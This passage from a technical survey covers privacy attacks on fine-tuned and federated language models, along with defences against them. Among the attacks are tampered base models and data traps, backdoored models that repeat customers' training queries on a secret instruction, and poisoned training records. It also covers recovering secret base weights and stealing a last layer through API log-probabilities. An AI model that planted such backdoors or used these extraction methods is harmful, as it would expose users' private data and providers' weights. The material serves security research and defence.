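100 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (200, 1, 101)

Dividing by 100 gives (2, 0.01, 1.01), which is close enough to the first input to identify the token.

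Each row still reveals only one token, so a single layer reveals at most r tokens. DAGER has a similar limit, and deeper layers of an honest model help little because their inputs already mix several tokens. MineGrad's server makes the earlier layers copy their input unchanged, so the original token vectors reach every layer. In the example, a second layer with weights of 1 and 100 would produce (2, 100, 101), which reveals the second token. At rank 4, four layers are enough to reveal 16 tokens.

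The server sets these weights mainly through the position vectors, which models such as BERT and GPT-2 add to each token's vector to mark its place in the text. It also starts LoRA training with the matrix A set to zero, instead of B as usual. The adapter still has no effect at first, but A's gradient already contains the text.

On texts of 16 tokens at rank 4, MineGrad recovered all or nearly all of the text from RoBERTa, BERT-base and GPT-2, and somewhat less from BERT-large. Recovery fell to about 79% in a test with 32 tokens. It recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens from batches of eight texts, and it recovered between 42% and 52% from batches of 64. For batches, the method recovers which words occurred at each position, but not which of them belong to the same text.

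The attack still worked with Adam, although Adam breaks the span test. Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry, but when a row contains essentially one token, the signs of its 768 numbers are enough to identify that token.

MineGrad works only if the server controls the position vectors, the frozen layers, the output layer and the starting adapter, and also sees the client's update. The attack would need a new design for Llama and many other recent models, which have no position vectors of this kind because they encode position inside each attention layer.

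The tampering also ruins the model. Sami and colleagues argue that this matters little in federated learning, because training often runs in the background on idle phones and the server needs only one round. But a hosted customer sees the loss at every step and would probably try the base model first. Also, only the provider sees the gradients in ordinary hosted fine-tuning. PEFTLeak and MineGrad are therefore mainly a threat to organisations that fine-tune a model together and let one party supply it.

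Sami and colleagues also tested defences against MineGrad. Adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 didn't stop it, and neither did setting 99% of the gradient's entries to zero, because most entries in the tampered model's gradient were already zero. Clipping the gradient to 1 did stop it. But if clipping only shortens the gradient, the direction still identifies the token, so an attacker who adapted might get around clipping unless the client also added noise.

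### Traps that survive training

A publisher who sees only the finished weights has more difficulty recovering training examples, because thousands of later training steps would normally blur the traces of an early example. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, solved this with "data traps", neurons that record one example and then switch off.

Suppose the input (2, 0, 1) activates a trap, and the error signal times the learning rate is 5. The training step lowers the neuron's weights by 5 × (2, 0, 1) = (10, 0, 5) and its bias by 5. The publisher knows the original values, so it can later divide the change in the weights by the change in the bias to recover (2, 0, 1). The same step also closes the trap. For the next input, (0, 1, 1), the weight change lowers the neuron's output by 5 × 1 = 5, because the two inputs overlap only in the third entry, and the bias change lowers it by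 another 5. The total drop of 10 puts the output well below zero, where the neuron stays inactive and no longer changes.

A trap fails if two examples in the same batch activate it, because it then stores a mixture of them. It also fails if the model classifies the captured example correctly, because the error signal then has the wrong sign and opens the trap further. Most of the pictures recovered from a small image classifier with 64 traps were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr also recovered dozens of training examples from BERT and a vision transformer. These models remained useful because the traps took up only part of each network.

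The researchers tested full fine-tuning for classification and left LoRA for future work. LoRA would freeze the weights that a trap writes to, so this design is a greater threat to customers who train and release a full checkpoint than to those who publish an adapter.

Developers who use differential privacy often accept a weak guarantee, with an epsilon above 9 in one case, because they assume real attackers learn much less than the theoretical maximum. With a tampered base model, Feng and Tramèr's attack came close to that maximum.

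Wen, Marchyok and colleagues had a more modest aim in a second paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024). They altered base models to make membership inference on the fine-tuned versions much more precise. The attacker only needs to query the fine-tuned model, and the method works on several common types of model, including language models that generate text.

### A publisher who only asks questions

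Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, showed that a publisher can extract a customer's fine-tuning queries through an ordinary endpoint. Before releasing the model, the publisher uses its own dataset to train the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user query from the training data that begins with a given word. When a customer fine-tunes the model on private data, the model learns the customer's queries, and the same instruction then makes it repeat those instead.

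The researchers trained four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples at a time. In the realistic version of the attack, the publisher doesn't know how the customer's queries begin and tries common opening words from public datasets. This recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. When the publisher knew all the opening words, the attack recovered up to 94.9%.

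Those rates required a lot of sampling. In the realistic version, the researchers drew 2,000 answers for each opening word that passed a filter, so trying 50 words could take 100,000 answers. The ideal version used up to 200 answers per training query, or a million in total. Many of the answers were partly invented. The publisher has no list of real queries to check them against, though real ones tend to recur. In a smaller test with 15,000 answers, the researchers recovered 39.6% of the queries from the tampered version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 5% from an untampered version.

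The tampering didn't noticeably harm the model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both with and without it, and its score for following instructions rose slightly. LoRA offered little protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, the closest of ten answers matched a real query by 63.1% with LoRA and 63.5% with full fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the match was 72.0% with LoRA and 81.5% with full fine-tuning. Rounding the finished model's weights to eight bits didn't help either.

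Zhang and colleagues report that the attack also works on mathematics problems, which look very different from the publisher's data. This robustness result needs a correction because the scores in its table are identical to those they give for a finance dataset. A separate test on mathematics problems does support the claim, with a match of 83.0% for the closest of ten answers.

They then tried several defences:

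- **Probing the model.** A customer could ask the model for training queries and see whether it is suspiciously good at repeating them. This worked when the secret instruction was in plain English, since a similar request recovered 26.7% of the queries. When the publisher used a nonsense phrase instead, the plain request recovered only 6.2%, close to the 4.6% from an untampered model.
- **Training for longer.** More passes over the data made the leak worse, because the model memorised the queries better.
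- **Differential privacy.** This cut the match from 83.0% to about 4% or less, even at an epsilon of 100, but it also removed most of the model's ability to solve the problems.
- **Training only on the answers.** Leaving the queries out of the loss cut the match from 63.5% to 14.3%, less than an untampered model leaks when trained on the queries.

Training only on the answers has almost no downside, and Tinker's tutorial script already does it. But the version of the Hugging Face training library that Zhang and colleagues used computes the loss on every token by default. The model still trains on the answers, though, so this defence wouldn't necessarily stop a backdoor designed to repeat them.

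Keeping the name of the base model secret doesn't help much. The publisher can add a second backdoor that makes the model answer a nonsense word with a fixed nonsense reply, then try that word on any endpoint to check whether it uses their model. Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected reply 99% of the time, and those fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B did so 81% of the time.

### A contributor to the training data

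Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a much weaker attacker in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. In their setting, a company fine-tunes an untampered base model on examples from many people. One contributor wants to recover the questions that the others submitted, and can query the finished model but see only the text it outputs.

The attacker submits ordinary questions and answers, along with exchanges in which a user requests a question on some topic and the reply is one of those questions. These exchanges train the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's. After training, the attacker requests questions on about 400 topics and concentrates on the topics where another model assigns the replies the lowest probability, since those replies are less likely to be generic.

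In the main tests, 100 of the 5,140 records came from the attacker, or about 2%. These are the shares of other people's questions that came out almost word for word:

| Model and dataset | Honest data | Poisoned data | Tampered base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 2.38% | 8.44% | 2.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.84% | 6.48% | 3.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics and code | 1.90% | 6.07% | 2.21% |
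| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and code | 1.19% | 1.28% | 0.99% |

The attacker's 100 records raised the number of exposed questions from roughly 120 to 425 in the first row but made hardly any difference in the last row. With more queries, the attacker recovered up to 19.31% of the mathematics questions from Qwen2.5-7B.

The last column shows Furukawa and Oprea's version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which did far worse than the original results suggest. Furukawa and Oprea trained for three passes instead of five, used specialised questions, and had a limit of about 40,000 answers per model. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a contributor is more dangerous than a publisher.

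An attacker who can't submit records directly may still be able to poison the data by chatting with a company's assistant, if the company trains on its chat logs. The attacker writes only the prompts, and the assistant writes the replies. Poisoning the data this way raised the leak from 2.38% to 3.49% in the first case in the table, and raised it at least slightly for all four models on both datasets.

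The poisoned records are hard to filter out because they look like normal training examples. The best filter tested caught 39% of them, and 63% of the records it flagged were clean. A language model used to rate each record's quality caught only 4%. Training only on the answers reduced the leak, but poisoning still made it worse in most tests.

Poisoning helps a competitor copy the model only slightly. Furukawa and Oprea extracted questions, collected the fine-tuned model's answers to them, and trained a new model on the pairs. On mathematics, the new model scored 31.0 for similarity to the reference answers with poisoning and 30.3 without, compared with 32.5 for the original. The larger harm is to the other contributors, whose questions may contain private details.

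### One federated client against the others

Unlike most contributors, a federated client repeatedly receives snapshots of the shared model during training. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2026), used these snapshots to extract phone numbers, passwords and similar secrets from other clients' data. Memorization of a secret is strongest just after a round in which the secret's owner took part and then gradually fades, so an intermediate snapshot can leak more than the final model.

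The attacker first has to find the snapshots whose training included secrets. Training on unusual strings such as card numbers changes certain layers near the end of the model much more than training on ordinary English does. The attacker fine-tunes two copies of the base model, one on ordinary text and one on ordinary text with made-up secrets added, and checks which copy each snapshot resembles. The attacker then exaggerates the changes in those layers, which makes the model more likely to repeat the secrets but has little effect on ordinary text. Finally, the attacker gives the model the words that come before a secret, such as "Your verification code is", and lets it continue.

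This passive version recovered up to 63% of the secrets without any help from the server. In an active version, the attacker also mixes the exaggerated weights into the updates it sends, which repeatedly reinforces the shared model's memorization of the secrets. This raised recovery to as much as 71%. If the server colludes, it can tell the attacker when a victim took part and hand over the victim's version of the model.

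Rashid and colleagues counted a secret as recovered if it appeared exactly among the model's three most likely continuations. The attacker must also know the text before the secret, which is realistic for automated emails and medical forms but not for most private writing. These figures therefore cannot be compared with the share of whole questions recovered in the crowdsourcing study.

The nearest hosted equivalent is a company that regularly retrains a model on new customers' data and releases every version. Someone who keeps the old versions could compare them in a similar way. An outsider could also try to exaggerate the changes in a downloaded adapter by raising γ, the constant that scales BA. Rashid and colleagues tested several defences for clients, including differential privacy and removing sensitive details before training, and recommend combining them.

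### What a customer could detect

A customer can check a downloaded model by testing how well it works or by confirming where it came from. Customers usually confirm the source with a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

| Attack | Effect on normal performance | Would a checksum reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTLeak and MineGrad | Ruins the model | Yes, if the model is supposed to match a public one |
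| Data traps | Small | Only in an altered copy of a trusted model |
| Secret instruction from the publisher | None found | Only in an altered copy of a trusted model |
| Poisoned training records | Small | No |
| Attack by a federated client | Little effect on ordinary text | No |

Wen and colleagues recommend that model developers publish checksums and that users insist on them, because this would make it harder to upload a tampered copy of a popular model. A service such as Tinker, which offers a fixed list of base models, can check them once for all its customers. But a checksum only proves that a file is the one its publisher released. It can't reveal a backdoor the publisher added before the first release, and an adapter from an unknown author on a marketplace has no trusted original to compare it with.

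Monitoring requests to the finished endpoint may be more effective against a publisher who has to query it. Tens of thousands of requests that repeat one strange instruction with different opening words would stand out in most companies' logs, and limiting requests per user would slow the extraction. Neither measure helps once the customer has published the weights, because the attacker can then run the model privately without limit.

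## Can fine-tuning expose a base model that is meant to stay secret?

In ordinary federated learning, the server sends the current model to every client, but a provider with a closed-weight model wants customers to be able to use and adapt the model without obtaining its weights. The attacker in this setting is a customer or someone who collects what several customers have published. How much the attacker can learn depends on whether the provider returns merged checkpoints, adapters, training metrics or output token probabilities.

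### Merged checkpoints

A merged checkpoint contains every weight of the fine-tuned model, so a provider that releases one gives away a close copy of its base model. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with three fine-tuned versions and found only minor differences between individual weights. A competitor who wants a strong model to build on would probably find the copy good enough.

The exact base matters more when fine-tuning was supposed to remove something. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and publish only versions with this training. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that an attacker can reconstruct the original from several such versions if the developer made them with LoRA. The attacker needs the merged weights of n models with the same base, but doesn't need the separate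 adapters or any training data. Each weight matrix then has the form

W′_i = W + M_i

where W is the secret matrix and M_i is the update γBA in checkpoint i, which has a rank of at most r. The attack, called Spectral DeTuning, treats each matrix in the model separately:

1. Average the n checkpoints to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each checkpoint. Replace each difference with the closest matrix of rank r, by computing its singular values and keeping the r strongest directions. The results are estimates of the updates M_i.
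3. Subtract each estimated update from its checkpoint, and average what is left to get a new guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Steps 2 and 3 each find the best answer while the other part stays fixed, so the fit never gets worse, but the attack can still settle on a poor solution. To avoid this, it starts by allowing only rank-1 updates and doubles the rank limit whenever progress stalls. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, more than 95% of the layers reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁶ or less with this schedule, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

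The attacker doesn't have to know r in advance. Subtracting one checkpoint from another cancels W and leaves M_i − M_j, whose rank is at most the sum of the two updates' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues used all such pairs to work out the rank of each update, and were correct in every one of hundreds of combinations. The same subtraction also shows when a checkpoint has a different base, because the difference then has full rank.

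### Why two checkpoints are not enough

Suppose the secret W is a 3-by-3 matrix of zeros, and each update has rank 1. The first checkpoint has a 1 in the top left corner, the second has a 1 in the centre, and all other entries are zero. An attacker with both checkpoints might guess that W has these rows:

(0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0)

Subtracting this guess from the first checkpoint gives the rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), which have rank 1. Subtracting it from the second gives (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), which also have rank 1. The wrong guess fits both checkpoints as well as the true base weights do, and so would a guess with any other number in place of −1.

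A third checkpoint has a 1 in the bottom right corner. Subtracting the guess from it gives the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first and third rows are independent, so the update would need rank 2, and the attacker can rule out the guess.

The same thing happens with larger matrices. The difference between two rank-r updates generally splits into two rank-r parts in a whole family of ways, with 2r² free parameters, or 512 at rank 16. In exact arithmetic, a third checkpoint normally settles the matter, provided that the updates point in different directions and the matrix has at least 3r rows and columns. Spectral DeTuning isn't that efficient, and Horwitz and colleagues used between 5 and 12 checkpoints. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scores, these are the typical errors per weight:

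| Base model | Rank | Checkpoints | Error of a single checkpoint | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 16 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B, trained to follow instructions | 64 | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B, also trained on human preferences | 64 | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

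The recovered models also behaved like the originals. The recovered Stable Diffusion produced almost the same images as the original, with a visual difference score of 0.009, compared with 0.514 for a single fine-tuned version. The adapters used to recover it came from users of Civitai, a public marketplace, so the attack doesn't depend on adapters trained under controlled lab conditions. Recovering Mistral 7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of older gaming graphics cards.

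Higher ranks make the attack harder. In tests on the Vision Transformer with a fixed number of checkpoints, raising the rank from 16 to 32 increased the typical error at least several hundredfold. By the counting argument above, the checkpoints should still contain enough information to recover the base model, and Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer checkpoints.

Spectral DeTuning also assumes that the updates have low rank. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) examined two popular models, one from the Mistral family and one from Google's Gemma family, whose developers had fine-tuned all the weights. The update to nearly every matrix had full or almost full rank. The attack therefore can't separate the base from the updates in such models, although each checkpoint is still a close copy of the base.

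Recovering the base model also harms customers. An attacker can subtract it from a customer's checkpoint, as with a public base model, and *PHLoRA* (2025) shows how to turn the difference into an ordinary adapter with the same singular-value method. The attacker can then run the strongest membership tests, which need both the base model and the adapter.

### Protecting a merged checkpoint

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and the usual tools from federated learning don't provide a good one. Clipping the update to a fixed length doesn't change its rank, and a shorter update leaves the checkpoint even closer to the base model.

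Aggregation would mean averaging several customers' updates before release. This raises the rank, since the average of ten rank-16 updates can have a rank of 160. But each customer would get a model trained partly on nine other companies' data, for those companies' purposes. Most customers would have no use for such a model, and releasing it would create a new way for every customer's data to leak.

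Adding a small random error to every weight makes exact recovery impossible, because it gives each difference full rank, but the attacker can probably still recover a usable base model. The noise has to be small enough for the customer's own model to work. Because the attacker averages several checkpoints, the recovered base contains less noise than any of them and should work at least as well. Rounding the merged weights to the base model's own precision may even help the attacker, since it can erase small updates and restore the original values.

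A developer can protect an unsafe original without restricting customers by doing the safety training once and making every variant from the result. Spectral DeTuning recovers the last version that all the checkpoints have in common, so the attacker gets the safety-trained model. This protects only the earlier version. To protect the shared base, the provider has to withhold the merged weights, and customers then can't run the model on their own machines or keep it when the provider retires it.

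### An adapter without its base

Releasing only the adapter is much safer for the provider. Spectral DeTuning works because W is present in every merged checkpoint, whereas an adapter file contains only B and A. Collecting more adapters from the same base gives an attacker more updates but no merged weights to subtract them from. There seems to be no published attack that recovers a model's frozen weights from adapters alone.

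An adapter still reveals something about the base model. Its file usually lists the layers it changes, and the sizes of B and A give the dimensions of those layers. Training could also leak a little about the base model's embedding table. In the first layer, plain gradient descent changes each row of A by a weighted sum of the input vectors, which come from that table. A customer normally knows the text but not the vectors. If the text were a single token repeated many times, each row would change by a multiple of that token's vector, and a customer who knew the starting values of A could work out the vector's direction. Adam would distort the result, and the method would not expose the frozen matrices deeper in the model.

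This case seldom arises, because a customer can't use an adapter without the base model. A closed provider would normally keep the adapter and run it for the customer, as OpenAI does. Offsite-tuning is a different kind of exception, because the provider deliberately gives the customer some of the base model's real layers.

### Training metrics

Customers need to see the training loss to know whether a job is working. The loss normally describes a model that changes at every step. But if the learning rate is so small that the weights hardly move, the loss on each example is the base model's loss on it. If the answer in an example is one token long and the reported loss is 2.3, the base model gave that token a probability of e⁻²·³, or about 10%. A customer could score any answer to any prompt this way, even if the provider's ordinary API never shows probabilities.

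*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports this leak in Google's API for fine-tuning Gemini models. The API accepted learning rates as low as about 10⁻⁴⁵, and the reported losses were identical for all rates below about 10⁻¹³, which indicates that training at those rates left the model effectively unchanged. The reported loss matched the base model's total loss on the answer, apart from an offset that seemed to depend only on the prompt. The match was almost perfect for long answers and noisier, but still informative, for short ones.

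Google's system shuffled the examples before training, which might have kept the researchers from matching losses to examples. But it used the same order for every dataset of a given size, so they could largely undo the shuffling. One job could score 1,000 examples, and fine-tuning jobs were free at the time.

The researchers told Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate of 0.001 and a minimum batch size of four. Labunets and colleagues listed the limits at several services that month:

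| Service | Lowest learning-rate setting | Smallest batch |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | 10⁻³ (previously 10⁻⁴⁵) | 4 (previously 1) |
| Google, Vertex AI | 10⁻⁴⁵ | Set automatically |
| OpenAI | 10⁻⁵ (previously 10⁻³¹) | 1 |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | 10⁻¹ | Set automatically |

The learning-rate figures aren't directly comparable because some services, including OpenAI, multiply the customer's setting by a rate of their own. A login problem also prevented the researchers from rechecking the Vertex AI limits in April.

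Like clipping, Google's minimum learning rate limits what a participant can do. It forces the model to change during training, so later losses no longer describe the base model. The first loss still does, because the system computes the loss on the first batch before changing any weights. An attacker can therefore get one loss from the unchanged base model per job, where a single job used to supply a thousand. Starting a job took between a few seconds and several minutes, so the attack is much slower but still possible.

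The minimum batch size is a form of aggregation, since the customer sees one average loss for four examples. Averaging protects less here than in federated learning, where the other contributions come from other people. A fine-tuning customer writes all four examples and could make them identical, so the average would equal the loss on that one example. The batch limit is useful mainly because the higher learning rate and the shuffling make such tricks harder to repeat thousands of times.

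A provider could also add noise to the losses it reports. Honest customers would hardly notice an error of 0.05 on a curve that falls from 2.5 to 1.2, but an attacker who compares very similar prompts needs to measure smaller differences. The provider would have to add the same error whenever a customer repeats a request, because averaging 100 answers with independent errors would reduce the noise tenfold. Even then, this would protect the model only partially, because Labunets and colleagues got useful results from a signal that was already noisy.

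They argue that limits on training settings hurt ordinary developers, because the best learning rate depends on the size of the dataset and low rates often make training more stable. The strength of this objection depends on where the provider sets the limit. Nobody needs a learning rate of 10⁻²⁰ to train a model, so banning such values doesn't hurt honest customers. OpenAI's limit was probably almost as harmless, but a model that learns at a hundred-thousandth of the normal speed still barely changes, so the limit may not have stopped the leak. Google's limit is far more effective but also more likely to exclude rates that an honest customer would want.

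Services for open-weight models, such as Tinker, avoid this dilemma, because a customer could get the same numbers by downloading the base model.

### Output probabilities

A language model's last layer turns the final hidden vector, a list of numbers, into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the first 7B Llama model, it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 logits can't vary independently.

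In the earlier example, the three tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a hidden vector (a, b) produces the scores a, b and a + b. The third score is always the sum of the other two, so if one prompt gives (2, 1, 3) and another gives (1, 3, 4), the scores for every further prompt are a linear combination of these two sets. An attacker who sees only the scores can count the linearly independent sets and conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

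If Q is a table of the scores for many prompts, then Q = WH, where W is the last layer and the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q can't exceed the model's width, which is the length of a hidden vector. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to measure the widths of commercial models. They sent more prompts than the width, computed the singular values of Q, and looked for where the values suddenly drop to almost zero. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

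The singular directions also give W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector leaves all the scores unchanged, so no one could distinguish the altered model from the original by querying them.

Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers add a number to the score of a chosen token. The attacker could use a large bias to push any token i into the top five, next to a reference token R. If the bias is B and the reported log-probabilities are y, the difference between the original scores is

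z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Repeating this for four tokens at a time yields the complete list of scores for a prompt. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack, with OpenAI's permission, on models available in January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
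| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, with very small errors, and then deleted the data. The direct damage was small because no one can run a copy of the model from a single layer. But the attack recovered nearly exact parameters from a commercial model at little cost, and it would also work on a fine-tuned endpoint. If the LoRA adapter leaves the last layer unchanged, as many do, the attack would recover the base model's own layer.

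OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack. Removing logit bias is the simplest fix, but developers use it legitimately, for example to force answers into a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. A milder option is to refuse requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much with only one of them.

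Averaging gives limited protection when applied to outputs. Vertex AI reported only the average log-probability of each answer, but if an answer is one token long, the average is that token's log-probability. A provider would need to report the average only for answers above a minimum length. Customers who use a model to pick one of several labels would then lose it, because their answers are too short.

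Adding noise to a model's scores protects its last layer better than its width. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added random errors to the scores of a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack found the right width at every level, even when the noise was as large as the scores, which would make the probabilities useless to customers. Carlini and colleagues found that rounding the weights of Llama 7B to eight or four bits did not meaningfully change the width they recovered.

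A provider that only wants to hide the model's width can do so more easily by adding false dimensions to the last layer and filling them with small random values. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. The added values were too small to affect the predictions much.

### Later attacks through the API

The restrictions seem to have spread gradually. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* still described OpenAI's API as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) gave much the same description in October. By July 2026, most commercial providers had removed logit bias and showed only the log-probability of the token the model generated,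 according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Ellis and colleagues found that an attacker can still estimate the width under these conditions. Their method sends thousands of strange prompts, such as mixtures of unrelated scripts, for which the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens. It samples each prompt up to a million times, until many of the same tokens have appeared under most of the prompts. The log-probabilities of these shared tokens form a table with no gaps, so the rank argument applies as before.

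On 32 open models, the attack's estimate of the width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the older attack. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate of this one number would cost $400,000. The vendors' restrictions therefore worked in practice, although they didn't remove the leak.

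Ellis and colleagues also timed the API's responses to long prompts. This time grows roughly with the model's number of layers, its width and the square of the prompt's length. Given an accurate width, they estimated the numbers of layers and parameters to within about 53% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. They haven't tested the timing method across varied commercial systems, where other customers' traffic and different hardware would make the measurements noisier.

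Attempts to recover more than the last layer have made little progress. Finlayson and colleagues studied a way to remove most of the remaining uncertainty about that layer. Models normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the scores lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, and fitting this ellipse determines the layer up to a rotation. They did this for a model of width 64. The computation grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model of width 4,096 would need about 70 billion times as much.

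A model's outputs may not contain enough information to recover the layers below the last one. Khilar built toy models whose inner layers differed but whose outputs matched to within rounding error. In one case, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a matrix could change without affecting the outputs, because no input reached them. A real model's inputs use its layers much more fully than this toy's did, so the share of hidden parameters is probably smaller. Still, some of the difficulty comes from missing information, which a better algorithm couldn't recover.

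A fine-tuning API that reports training losses could weaken a provider's restrictions on output probabilities. The loss at a tiny learning rate gives the log-probability of any token the customer chooses, which logit bias used to provide. To measure a width of 4,096, an attacker would need the values of more than 4,096 tokens under more than 4,096 prompts, or about 17 million one-token examples. At 1,000 examples per job, that would take about 17,000 jobs. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the losses for short answers may be too noisy.

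### Why differential privacy does not protect the weights

Differentially private fine-tuning protects the customer's data but not the base model. Its guarantee compares two training runs that start from the same base model, one with a given record and one without it, and requires the probability of any result to be nearly the same in both. Because the base model is the same in both runs, the guarantee doesn't limit how much the result reveals about that model. A provider that ignored the customer's data and published its base weights would satisfy the strictest possible guarantee, with an epsilon of zero.

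The noise from private training doesn't stop Spectral DeTuning either. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. When it trains a LoRA adapter, the noise goes into the matrices B and A. Their product still has a rank of at most r, however noisy they are, so the merged checkpoint is still the secret W plus a low-rank update, which is all the attack requires.

The guarantee also does not cover pretraining data. Fine-tuning can make it easier to extract text that the base model memorised from that data, although *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found no consistent effect in its tests on Llama 2.

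A similar guarantee could in principle cover the weights themselves, but it would require the outputs to be nearly the same whichever base model the provider used. Customers pay for a particular model because its outputs are better than another's, and the guarantee would remove that difference.

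## What does secure aggregation protect, and from whom?

Gradient inversion in federated learning usually requires the server to see each client's update separately. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates, which is enough to improve the model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known version, designed for phones, which have slow connections and often go offline.

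### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. All arithmetic in this example is modulo 100, so 106 becomes 6 and −10 becomes 90.

Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 9 and 2. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 on 64, and clients 2 and 3 on 18. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask:

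Client 1: 5 + 37 + 64 = 106, sent as 6

Client 2: 9 − 37 + 18 = −10, sent as 90

Client 3: 2 − 64 − 18 = −80, sent as 20

The server adds 6, 90 and 20 to get 116, which wraps around to 16. This is also the sum of the updates 5, 9 and 2, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing from a single message, because client 1 was equally likely to send 6 whatever its update was. The range only has to be large enough that the true sum never wraps around.

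A real update contains millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. To save traffic, each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed, which both expand into the same long list of random numbers. They derive the seed using Diffie-Hellman key agreement, a standard method that lets two parties create a shared secret even if the server relays all their messages.

### Clients that drop out

If client 3 goes offline before sending its message, the server has 6 + 90 = 96 instead of 14, because the masks 64 and 18 no longer cancel. The server can subtract the masks (96 − 82 = 14) if it learns them. Each client therefore splits the key to its masks into shares in advance and gives one to every other client. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. With t = 2, for example, the key could be the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical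 axis, and each share could be another point on the line.

This backup can expose client 3's update if client 3 was only slow. Its message of 20 may arrive after the server has recovered the masks, and the server can then compute 20 + 82 = 102, which wraps around to the update, 2. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask and splits that mask into shares too. If client 3's private mask is 50, its late message is 70, and removing the shared masks leaves 52. The other clients help the server remove client 3's shared masks if it dropped out, or its private mask if it took part, but never both.

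A dishonest server could tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it hadn't. With ten clients and a threshold of five, it could collect five shares of each kind. With a threshold of six, it would need 12 shares, but each of the ten clients gives only one. The threshold must therefore be more than half of the clients, or more than two thirds if almost a third of them might collude with the server. Clients also need a trusted way to check each other's identities. Otherwise the server could impersonate everyone except client 3 and learn all of client 3's masks.

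### What the protocol costs

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, each client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. With 16,384 clients and 17 million numbers, the factor is 1.98.

Dropouts are much more expensive. These are the server's computing times for updates of 100,000 numbers:

| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
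|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.9 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

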